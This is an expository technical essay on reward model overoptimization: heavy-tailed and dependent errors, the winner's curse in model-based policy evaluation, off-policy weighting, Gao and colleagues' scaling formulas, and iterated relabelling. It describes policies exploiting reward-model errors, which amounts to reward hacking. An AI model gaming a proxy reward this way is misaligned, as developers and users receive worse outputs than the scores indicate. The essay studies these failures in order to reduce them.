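A Bayesian who knows that the noise has heavy tails can still correct for it when choosing from a fixed set of answers. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and the noise has the symmetric density 2/(4 + z²)^(3/2). The chance of an error above t is close to 1/t² for large t, and the median absolute error is 1.15. The table compares the posterior mean under this noise with the posterior mean under normal noise that has the same median absolute error.

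| Score | Posterior mean with normal noise | Posterior mean with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 25.4 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed noise, the posterior mean is no longer a fixed fraction of the score. It peaks at about 0.67 for a score of about 3.2, then falls back towards the prior mean of zero. A score of 100 requires either a true reward near 100, which the prior makes practically impossible, or an error near 100, which occurs about once in 10,000 answers. The error is much more likely, and it leaves the score with almost no information about the answer. For a large score s, the posterior mean is approximately 3/s, because the density of the noise needed to reach s from a true reward x is roughly proportional to 1/(s − x)³, which increases only slightly with x.

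Shrinkage therefore changes the choice, even though every score is equally noisy. Choosing the highest score gives an average true reward of about 0.5 with ten candidates, 0.26 with a hundred and 0.03 with ten thousand. A Bayesian with ten thousand candidates would pick one that scored about 3.2 and get an average true reward of about 0.67. A cruder correction is to treat all scores above 3 as equal to 3 and pick at random among the tied candidates, which gives an average of a little over 0.5 however many candidates there are.

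Statisticians studied this behaviour long before anyone trained reward models. In 1973, Dawid published a short paper on posterior expectations for large observations. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that a suitable heavy-tailed model disregards some sources of information when the sources conflict strongly enough. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, study the problem with the same class of distributions used in the theorem about returning to the starting average. They describe choosing heavy-tailed distributions so that the model resolves conflicts in favour of the more credible source.

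This literature offers considerable support for the view that statisticians had already solved the problem, at least for independent noise. But the modeller has to decide whether the noise or the prior has the heavier tail. The model discounts extreme scores if the noise does, and leaves them largely unchanged if the prior does, as in Meta's method for A/B tests. A designer who wrongly assumes normal noise will still choose the highest score.

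The data may not settle the question either. In the example above, comparing 300 scores with careful human judgments would reveal about three errors above 10 and probably none above 100. The designer would have to extrapolate to the errors that matter most when there are ten thousand candidates. O'Hagan and Pericchi also caution that existing proofs do not begin to cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

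The same correction could help in training if the developer used the posterior mean as the reward. In the example, the posterior mean never exceeds about 0.67, so the policy cannot gain from making errors larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also notes that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure, and that researchers training agents on Atari games limit each reward to between −1 and 1. The paper warns against doing this when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. A trading agent with rewards limited this way would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

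### Tail measurements on reward models

Whether this matters for language models depends partly on how heavy the tails of their reward models' scores are. In 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. It used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

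Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also used a search method that repeatedly replaces tokens to increase the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats. At the same divergence, every answer a policy wrote could come from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary output. The search therefore found nothing close to the very large rewards at low KL divergence that the KL construction needs.

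This is fairly good evidence about ordinary sampling from those two models, but weaker evidence about the tail as a whole, because the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences. The tests also measured the scores rather than their errors, although light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. A model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts, so its scores are always bounded. The practical question is whether they behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that optimization can reach.

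More recent evidence suggests that whether a reward model looks heavy-tailed depends on where the responses it scores come from. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but that the tails were heavier when they trained a policy directly to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

### Errors that depend on true reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that real errors are probably not independent of true reward. The reassuring results for light-tailed errors require independence, but the KL construction doesn't.

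Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They first let true reward and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, the average true reward of answers that score above t still rises without limit, approximately as

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × t.

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 when true reward and error are independent, 0.71 when their covariance is 0.25, and 1 when it is −0.25. As long as the error varies less than true reward, dependence changes how quickly true reward rises but not whether it does. If the error varies more than true reward and is sufficiently negatively correlated with it, the multiplier is negative, although such a proxy would already be negatively correlated with true reward before any selection.

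Other kinds of dependence can stop stricter selection from raising true reward, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true rewards are standard normal. Answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have none. If every answer had errors with a variance of 4, stricter selection would raise true reward without limit. Removing the errors from the best and worst answers makes selection worse, because very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because the noisy answers most likely to get very high scores are those with true rewards near 1, but the paper is right that true reward stops improving.

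In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the outcome is worse than catastrophic Goodhart. True reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse answers tend to receive larger errors. In a version of their model where the chance of an error above t is 1/t², answers scoring above t have an average true reward of about 1/t². For answers scoring above 100, that average is about 0.0001, so selection picks nearly the worst answers available. With a somewhat lighter tail, true reward falls even faster as the threshold rises. The example is artificial, but it shows that independence limits the damage heavy tails can do.

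Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Open reward models look light-tailed, and light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore suggests that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. It also allows that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

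## Systematic errors where the data are sparse

Unlike heavy-tailed noise, which can average zero, systematic errors have a nonzero average. If they affect only a kind of output that is rare in the data, they will barely affect tests of a reward model's accuracy, but optimization can then make that kind of output common.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in statistics and decision analysis, without reference to AI. It criticizes a common procedure called model-based evaluation. An analyst fits a model to past data and uses it to predict how each person would do under each option. The analyst then chooses the policy (here, a rule for assigning options to people) with the best predicted outcomes and reports those predictions as the policy's benefit. A developer who runs best-of-N and reports the winner's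 proxy reward does much the same thing.

### Accuracy on past data

Model-based evaluation overstates a policy's value by the model's average error on the assignments the policy makes. Accuracy tests measure the average error on the assignments in past data, and the two averages can be very different.

Suppose a model's average squared error on past data is 0.01, and one in 1,000 past assignments was of some unusual kind. If all the error comes from those assignments, their average squared error is 10, so their typical error is about 3.2. A policy that makes only such assignments could look about 3.2 better than it is, although the typical error on past data is only 0.1.

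### A straight line fitted to unlimited data

In the first example from Bastani and colleagues, the option is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. Past doses are spread evenly over the whole range, the outcomes contain no noise, and the analyst has unlimited data. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and least squares gives it a slope of

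(1 + t₀)/2 × maximum.

If the maximum is 100 and t₀ is 0.99, the slope is 99.5. The model therefore recommends t = 1 and predicts an outcome of 99.5, but the real outcome there is 0. The best dose would have given 100, and a dose chosen at random would have given 50 on average.

By the usual measures this is an excellent model. With t₀ = 0.99, its average squared error is about 33, while the variance of the outcomes is 833, so it explains 96 percent of the variation. With t₀ = 0.999, it explains 99.6 percent, and the recommended dose is still worthless. A calibration check, which compares average predictions with average outcomes among cases with similar predictions, would also show only a small discrepancy. With t₀ = 0.99, the tenth of cases with the highest predictions has an average prediction of 94.5 and an average outcome of 90.9.

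This is extremal Goodhart caused by an estimator that is too simple, although the bad doses lie inside the range of the past data. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop might be unlikely in practice. They needed one because their example has a single variable. With many variables, a model can be wrong on many more rare combinations of values, and optimization searches through all of them.

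### Why sample splitting fails

To correct for selection noise, an analyst might fit one model on half of the data to choose the policy and a second model on the other half to evaluate it. This works if each model's error for every option averages zero over repeated datasets. The second model's errors are then independent of the choice, so on average they don't favor the chosen option.

In the dose example, both halves produce a line with a slope of 99.5, so the second model also predicts 99.5 for t = 1. Splitting the data makes the random errors of the two models independent, but it doesn't remove an error that both models learn. Collecting more data only makes the models agree more closely.

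The analyst could still catch the mistake by using the outcomes in the other half of the data directly instead of fitting another line to them. Past cases with doses above 0.999 had an average outcome of 5. The same three researchers' earlier paper on inference-aware policy optimization uses held-out data this way.

### A correct model with a penalty on its coefficients

A more flexible model could represent the drop at high doses. But flexible models need regularization, a penalty or restriction that stops them from fitting noise, and regularization can introduce its own systematic error.

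The second example uses ridge regression, which chooses coefficients to minimize the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. It is a form of shrinkage, since it pulls the coefficients towards zero. An agency places refugees in city A or city B. Each refugee has one characteristic x, with a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is bx plus noise in either city, with b positive. The choice of city therefore makes no difference. The model is

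outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 0 for city A and 1 for city B. It can represent the truth exactly, with β₂ = b and the other two coefficients equal to zero.

In the past, the agency sent almost everyone to B. For those people t is 1, so x and tx are the same number. The data show clearly that β₂ + β₃ is close to b, but contain little information about how to divide b between the two coefficients. The penalty therefore determines the split. It is λb² if β₂ gets all of b, but only λb²/2 if b is split evenly, so ridge regression makes both coefficients about b/2. The predictions for B are still about bx, which is correct, but the predictions for A are about bx/2.

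The model now implies that people with negative x would do better in A, so the optimized policy assigns them to A. The predicted gain is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero.

Suppose b is 10, the split is exactly even, and the agency sent one refugee in 1,000 to A. The average squared error on past data is then 0.025, negligible next to an outcome variance of about 101. Under the new policy, half the refugees go to A, and the average squared error rises to 12.5, 500 times as much.

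A ridge model fitted to fresh data would split b in the same way, so a second model would also predict the imaginary gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for suitable penalties, as the data grow, the prediction error shrinks to zero and models fitted to separate datasets converge, but the overstatement stays above about 0.13b.

This result holds only under fairly special conditions. The share of people sent to A has to shrink as the dataset grows, and λ has to be at least 64 times that share. If the share were fixed and the penalty shrank as data accumulated, the bias would eventually disappear. Ridge regression also gives the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero, and a penalty as strong as the proof's corresponds to a prior that makes a coefficient of size b practically impossible, so a defender of the statistical view could fairly reply that the analyst chose a bad prior.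 Still, the analyst could have checked the model's accuracy, its stability and its agreement with a second model without finding anything wrong.

### A simulation in which no policy can help

In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm for placing refugees. A model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, and a second program chooses the assignment with the highest predicted employment within each location's capacity. Ahani and colleagues proposed a similar system in 2021. Both groups evaluated their assignments with the same models used to choose them, and the two papers reported employment gains of 22 to 75 percent. Agencies in several countries have since used such systems to place thousands of refugees.

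Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembles the American data in the 2018 paper, with 43 locations and similar refugees. A refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so moving someone to a better location helps that person exactly as much as it hurts the person who gives up that place. When every location is full, all assignments have the same expected employment rate, and no policy can beat random assignment.

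They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The estimated gains were about 60 percent with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 paper. They were smaller with the other two types, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty and a kind of random forest designed to reduce bias, but none of these gains were real. All three models were well calibrated and fairly accurate on test data.

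The 60 percent figure probably includes a lot of ordinary selection noise, because the same trees chose the assignment and evaluated it. Bastani and colleagues also evaluated each type of model's assignment with 250 models trained on bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original one. The imaginary gain from the trees shrank but stayed large, and most of the gain from the random forests disappeared. The lasso's gain did not shrink at all. Bastani and colleagues believe that the lasso model was misspecified, and was so stable that retraining it reproduced the same error. The lasso result is therefore the simulation's best evidence of systematic error, but bootstrap samples overlap with the original data, so they are a weaker test than fully separate samples would be.

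The type of model that did worst varied between versions of the simulation, and Bastani and colleagues caution against ranking the types on these results. The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain whether or not there is one, but they say it doesn't show that real refugee matching is ineffective.

### How often researchers rely on the method

To find out how common model-based evaluation is, Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data and then used it to optimize a decision. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111 based on their titles and abstracts, and reading the full texts left 55. All but two of the 55 used model-based evaluation.

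Of those 53 papers, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. As justification, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none accounted for the optimization.

The survey covers one journal, *Management Science*, and the screening favored papers whose abstracts claimed an improvement. The survey doesn't establish that any particular claim was false. But the journal published Smith and Winkler's paper on the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if statisticians had solved the problem of selection noise by then, many researchers who published there were not applying the solution.

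### Weighting the outcomes that people actually had

Inverse probability weighting avoids predictions altogether. It estimates how a new policy would do from the outcomes of past cases, and gives more weight to cases that the new policy would make more common. If π₀(t | x) is the probability that the old policy gave option t to a person with characteristics x, and π(t | x) is the same probability under the new policy, the estimate is

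average over past cases of [π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)] × outcome.

Suppose that, in the two-city example, the agency had placed 100,000 refugees at random and sent 100 of them to A. About 50 of those 100 have negative x, and the new policy would also have sent them to A. Each gets a weight of 1,000, because the old policy sent one person in 1,000 there. The roughly 50,000 people with positive x who went to B get a weight of about 1, and everyone else gets zero. The people with negative x who went to A did just as badly, on average, as similar people in B, so the estimated gain is zero on average, which is correct.

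The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the old probabilities and chose the new policy without using these outcomes. But here, the part of it that covers half of the population depends on only 50 people.

A variant called augmented inverse probability weighting, or doubly robust estimation, starts from a model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors on past cases. If the probabilities are known, the model's errors don't bias the result, and a good model makes it more precise.

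In the refugee simulation, weighting gave the right answer on average, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have gone by chance to the location the new policy would choose for them. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" regime, in which an analyst has enough data to train a convincing model but too little to check its recommendations.

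### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded with a new analysis. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* applied weighting to real placements by an American resettlement agency, which had assigned refugees almost at random. It evaluated the original models from 2018, and newer models on updated data. About 34 percent of the refugees in each dataset had found work under the agency's own assignments.

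The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points for the simplest version of each analysis, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Models | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Newer | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

All thirty estimates, three weighted estimates from each of ten versions of the analysis, were positive, though six of the intervals extended below zero. The versions include many of the same refugees, so the estimates are far from independent, but they are still fairly good evidence that matching helps.

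Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results, but the intervals are too wide to establish that. For the original models, the interval from inverse probability weighting includes both no gain and a gain twice as large as the model predicted.

Bansak and colleagues also suggest why their models might not have been too optimistic. Regularization may have flattened the real differences between locations, so that the models found a good assignment but underestimated its benefit. In the two-city example, regularization instead created a difference that didn't exist. The analyst needs real outcomes to find out which happened. For the newer models, which are Bayesian, Bansak and colleagues add the argument from probability that posterior means already account for selection. They note that this depends on a reasonable prior.

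### Options that the old policy never chose

Weighting gives no information about options that the old policy never tries, and more data from that policy doesn't help. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimate leaves out any reward those options would have brought, which amounts to counting it as zero.

In an example based on theirs, rewards lie between −1 and 0. A good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and uses only options that appear in the data. A bad policy averages −0.7, because 60 percent of the time it picks untried options worth −1. Weighting ignores those choices and gives the bad policy a value of −0.1 as well, so an optimizer might choose it even with unlimited data.

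Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies: forbidding untried options, filling the gaps with predictions, and allowing only policies that rarely choose untried options. Filling the gaps with predictions brings back the risk of model error. They found restricting the policies particularly effective. Like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, this restriction keeps the new policy near the old one.

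### Weights for long outputs

Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in principle developers could evaluate a new policy by weighting graded answers from the starting policy. But an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times as likely, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 13,800. A few such answers can dominate the estimate.

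*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If each token's ratio averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the others, the average squared weight is 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by this average, and is roughly how many equally weighted answers would be as informative. For 10,000 answers, it is about 3,700 if each has 100 tokens, and less than 1 if each has 1,000.

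Developers often cap the largest weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that this limits their influence but introduces bias. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that companies offering models through an online interface often don't reveal the probabilities needed to compute the weights.

Stabilizing the weights may not be enough. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts. Stabilization raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent of the data to more than 80 percent, but the weighted estimates ranked only 47 percent of pairs of policies correctly, about as well as guessing. For policies that differed meaningfully from the one that wrote the logged answers, only 19 to 49 percent of those answers resembled what the new policy typically wrote. The rankings failed because of this lack of coverage, which adjusting the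 weights cannot fix.

### Best-of-N, and grading new outputs

Best-of-N weights are much better behaved because they never exceed N, however long the answer is. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and ties are negligible, best-of-N makes it N × F^(N−1) times as likely, so the weight depends only on the answer's rank. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate best-of-N from logged answers without knowing their probabilities. Developers need such estimates to choose N because they can't detect overoptimization from proxy reward alone.

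In one simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues, with N = 256 and a deliberately flawed reward estimator, the model-based estimate was off by 0.37 on average, and none of its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value. The augmented estimate was off by 0.003, and 94 percent of its intervals did. Precision still falls as N grows. The formula for the weights implies an effective sample size of about 2/N times the number of logged answers, so 4,000 graded answers are worth about 31 at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also offer a pessimistic rule, which chooses N using a lower confidence bound on the improvement.

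A developer can also generate answers with the new policy cheaply and then grade them, whereas a resettlement agency can't place the same family twice. Careful grading is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan scored the new answers with an inexpensive language-model judge. They calibrated its scores against a small set of GPT-5 labels, which they treated as correct. This method ranked 94 percent of the pairs correctly on average.

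It is also a form of model-based evaluation, calibrated on the old policy's answers. To test whether the calibration still held, they compared the judge's calibrated scores with GPT-5's labels on a small sample of each new policy's answers. For a policy designed to be unhelpful, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average. In reinforcement learning, a developer would have to keep repeating this check with new labels, because each update to the policy can change which errors matter.

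## Overoptimization of reward models trained on noise-free labels

In experiments that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022, overoptimization reduced true reward even though the labels had no noise. Human preference labels are noisy, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, but these results suggest that removing the noise would not be enough to prevent overoptimization.

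### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They built 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of answers to the same instruction from the policy and always labeling the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N with N up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Because scoring answers with the gold model took little compute, they could track the true reward throughout optimization.

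One of their examples uses a weak proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a remark about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. However, the pattern is erratic for single questions and becomes smooth only in averages over many. For this riddle, the highest-scoring answer among 30,000, about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

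### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d).

Here β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Both α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

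For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Since best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, this corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats and falls to zero at 55 nats.

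Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

The coefficients can't be compared across the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same change in reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked fairly similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

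### Why normal noise cannot explain the fall

With independent normal noise, expected true reward rises linearly with the score, because the shrinkage factor b is always positive. Best-of-N selects only on the score, so the winner's average true reward rises whenever the average winning score does. More noise flattens the curve but never turns it downwards.

Even if the noise isn't exactly normal, a higher score never means a lower expected true reward, provided the logarithm of the noise's density is concave, as it is for uniform and exponential noise. A fall in expected true reward as the score rises must therefore have another cause, such as heavy-tailed noise or errors that depend on the answer.

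This argument is stronger for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, where a policy might give up some quality to increase the error, as it might with heavy-tailed noise.

Gao and colleagues also applied a correction much like shrinkage. After the experiments, they multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the proxy's predicted preferences best matched the gold model's on held-out pairs. Multiplying by a constant cannot make a rising proxy curve match a gold curve that turns downwards.

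### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues used Goodhart's law to interpret the two coefficients. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial slope of the gold score. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so they took the difference between the proxy slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of β, since optimization moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

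The interpretation of β is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations. Any error that grows with optimization would bend the curve, including the heavy-tailed and dependent errors described earlier.

The coefficient α is also not a clean measurement of selection noise. Suppose gold and proxy scores are jointly normal across the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of ρ, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest expected proxy score at distance d then raises the gold score by √2 × ρ × d. In this idealized case, β is zero and α is √2 × ρ, so a more accurate reward model should have a higher α. In reinforcement learning, however, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, and only β fell as the models grew. Perhaps so much of the KL divergence in training came from changes irrelevant to the reward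 that α reveals little about ρ.

A reward model trained on noise-free labels can also have estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample of comparisons. A comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much, and many reward functions agree with the same 90,000 comparisons. Another sample would have produced a somewhat different reward model.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train the reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially. So at least part of the overoptimization was due to estimation error, which more data of the same kind can reduce.

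The rest could be misspecification, which is likely in experiments where the gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers choose this size gap to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for any finite network to capture. Larger proxies do better, but this doesn't show how much misspecification matters, because larger pretrained models may also learn more from the same data. Gao and colleagues offer weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that error through larger size or more data.

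The setup also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If the gold model gave high scores to confidently stated mistakes, those scores would count as true reward.

### Experiments with and without label noise

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) directly compared noise-free and noisy labels in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, either leaving the labels intact or corrupting them with 25 percent noise. They then measured best-of-N on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. True reward sometimes rose and then fell even with intact labels, so overoptimization does not require label noise. The effect was stronger with noisy labels and more apparent with less data.

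Not every run had a single peak. In some, true reward fell from the start. In others, where the reward models were trained on noisy labels, it declined or stayed flat and then rose again at large N, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

They also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N increases or changes direction exactly once. This can't be right as stated. Suppose that, when answers are ranked by proxy score, the bottom half have a true reward of 0, the next 49 percent have 1, the next 0.99 percent have 0, and the top 0.01 percent have 1. The average true reward is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.92 for best-of-5, 0.06 for best-of-500 and 0.99 for best-of-50,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score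 increases. That may be typical, but a developer who tunes N can't assume it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. This peak grew linearly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and only the results for the larger proxies gave evidence against it.

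They repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random but weighted toward the better answer, which changed about a third of the labels. The same formula still fit, though slightly less well, so label noise did not change the basic way the peak depends on data over this range.

Their explanation is a simple model in which true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the allowed KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

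σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit grows with d in the familiar way. The second is roughly the value of the best among 2pM normal draws, because the data contain no information about answers that appear in no comparison. It grows very slowly, and even with p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it only from about 4.7σ to 5.2σ.

This model explains why limited data cap the gain, but not why true reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches this cap, the proxy is the posterior mean of each answer's reward. The posterior mean already accounts for selection, so further optimization can stop raising true reward but can't lower it. That favors the statistical view. For true reward to fall, the reward model must differ from the posterior mean, for example by giving high scores to kinds of answers on which it has no data.

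### Proxies with no estimation error

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also removed estimation error. They specified both the true reward and the proxy exactly, in small artificial environments such as grids where an agent moves between squares. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make a series of proxies. An algorithm that knew the environment completely then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

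Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and from there the proxy reward may rise while the true reward falls.

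A robot with one hour for housework is a simple example. The true reward is 2 for an hour of washing dishes and 1 for an hour of sweeping, but the proxy swaps these values. The robot starts idle and raises the proxy fastest by adding sweeping time twice as fast as washing time. When the hour is full, it washes for 20 minutes and sweeps for 40, and true reward has risen from 0 to 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only if sweeping replaces washing, so the robot ends up sweeping for the whole hour and true reward falls to 1.

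Nothing in this example is noisy or unknown to the optimizer, and more data about how rooms and dishes behave would not help. Shrinking both proxy values by the same factor would not help either, because the robot would follow the same path. Knowing that the proxy's weights might be wrong would help, and Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

The 19.3 percent figure depends on the environments and random rewards used in the experiments, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs with language models. The experiments do show that true reward can rise and then fall without label noise or estimation error.

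### New labels for the policy's new answers

If the reward model's errors appear where the policy has moved away from the training data, a natural remedy is to collect labels there. The developer trains the policy for a while, has people compare its new answers, trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and resumes training the policy with it.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this procedure. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

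k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d) + βd log k.

The first part is the gain from a single round over the whole distance, and the new labels add βd log k. The α term does not change. They take this to mean that relabelling reduces the extremal errors that β reflects but not selection noise, because each new reward model has new noise to select on.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If each round stops at its own peak, k rounds would gain k times as much as one. In the earlier example with a peak of 1.36, four rounds would gain 5.4. This is optimistic even for small k, and it can't hold for very large k because the gain would grow without limit.

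In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies that mostly had 70 million parameters. Relabelling clearly helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive at those divergences. But improvements levelled off after about three rounds, whereas the formula implies that they keep adding up, and some overoptimization remained after four.

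The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Some of that advantage probably came from the larger amount of data, but reward models trained on only the latest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size, also prevented the collapse. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number.

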